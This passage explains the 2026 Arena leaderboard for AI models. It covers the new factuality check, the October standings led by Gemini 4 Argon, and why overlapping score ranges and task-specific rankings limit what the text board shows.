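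Arena has also stopped relying on votes alone. In 2026 it added a factuality measure that extracts the checkable claims in an answer and verifies them, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report on the August data. By then the text leaderboard had collected more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models.

IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a summary from a Chinese technology site, lists the standings for 12–18 October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the text board with 1,525 ± 9 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,507 ± 8. These ranges do not quite overlap, so the lead is probably real, but Claude's range overlaps with those of the next seven models. By Arena's formula, Argon would beat the 30th-place model, which had 1,476 points, only about 57% of the time.

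In Arena's earlier analysis, a change of tone shifted scores by much more than that lead. The order also depends heavily on the task. OpenAI had no model in the top ten for text, but its GPT-6 Astra came second for building web pages. A company choosing a model to build its website from the text ranking alone would have passed over Astra.
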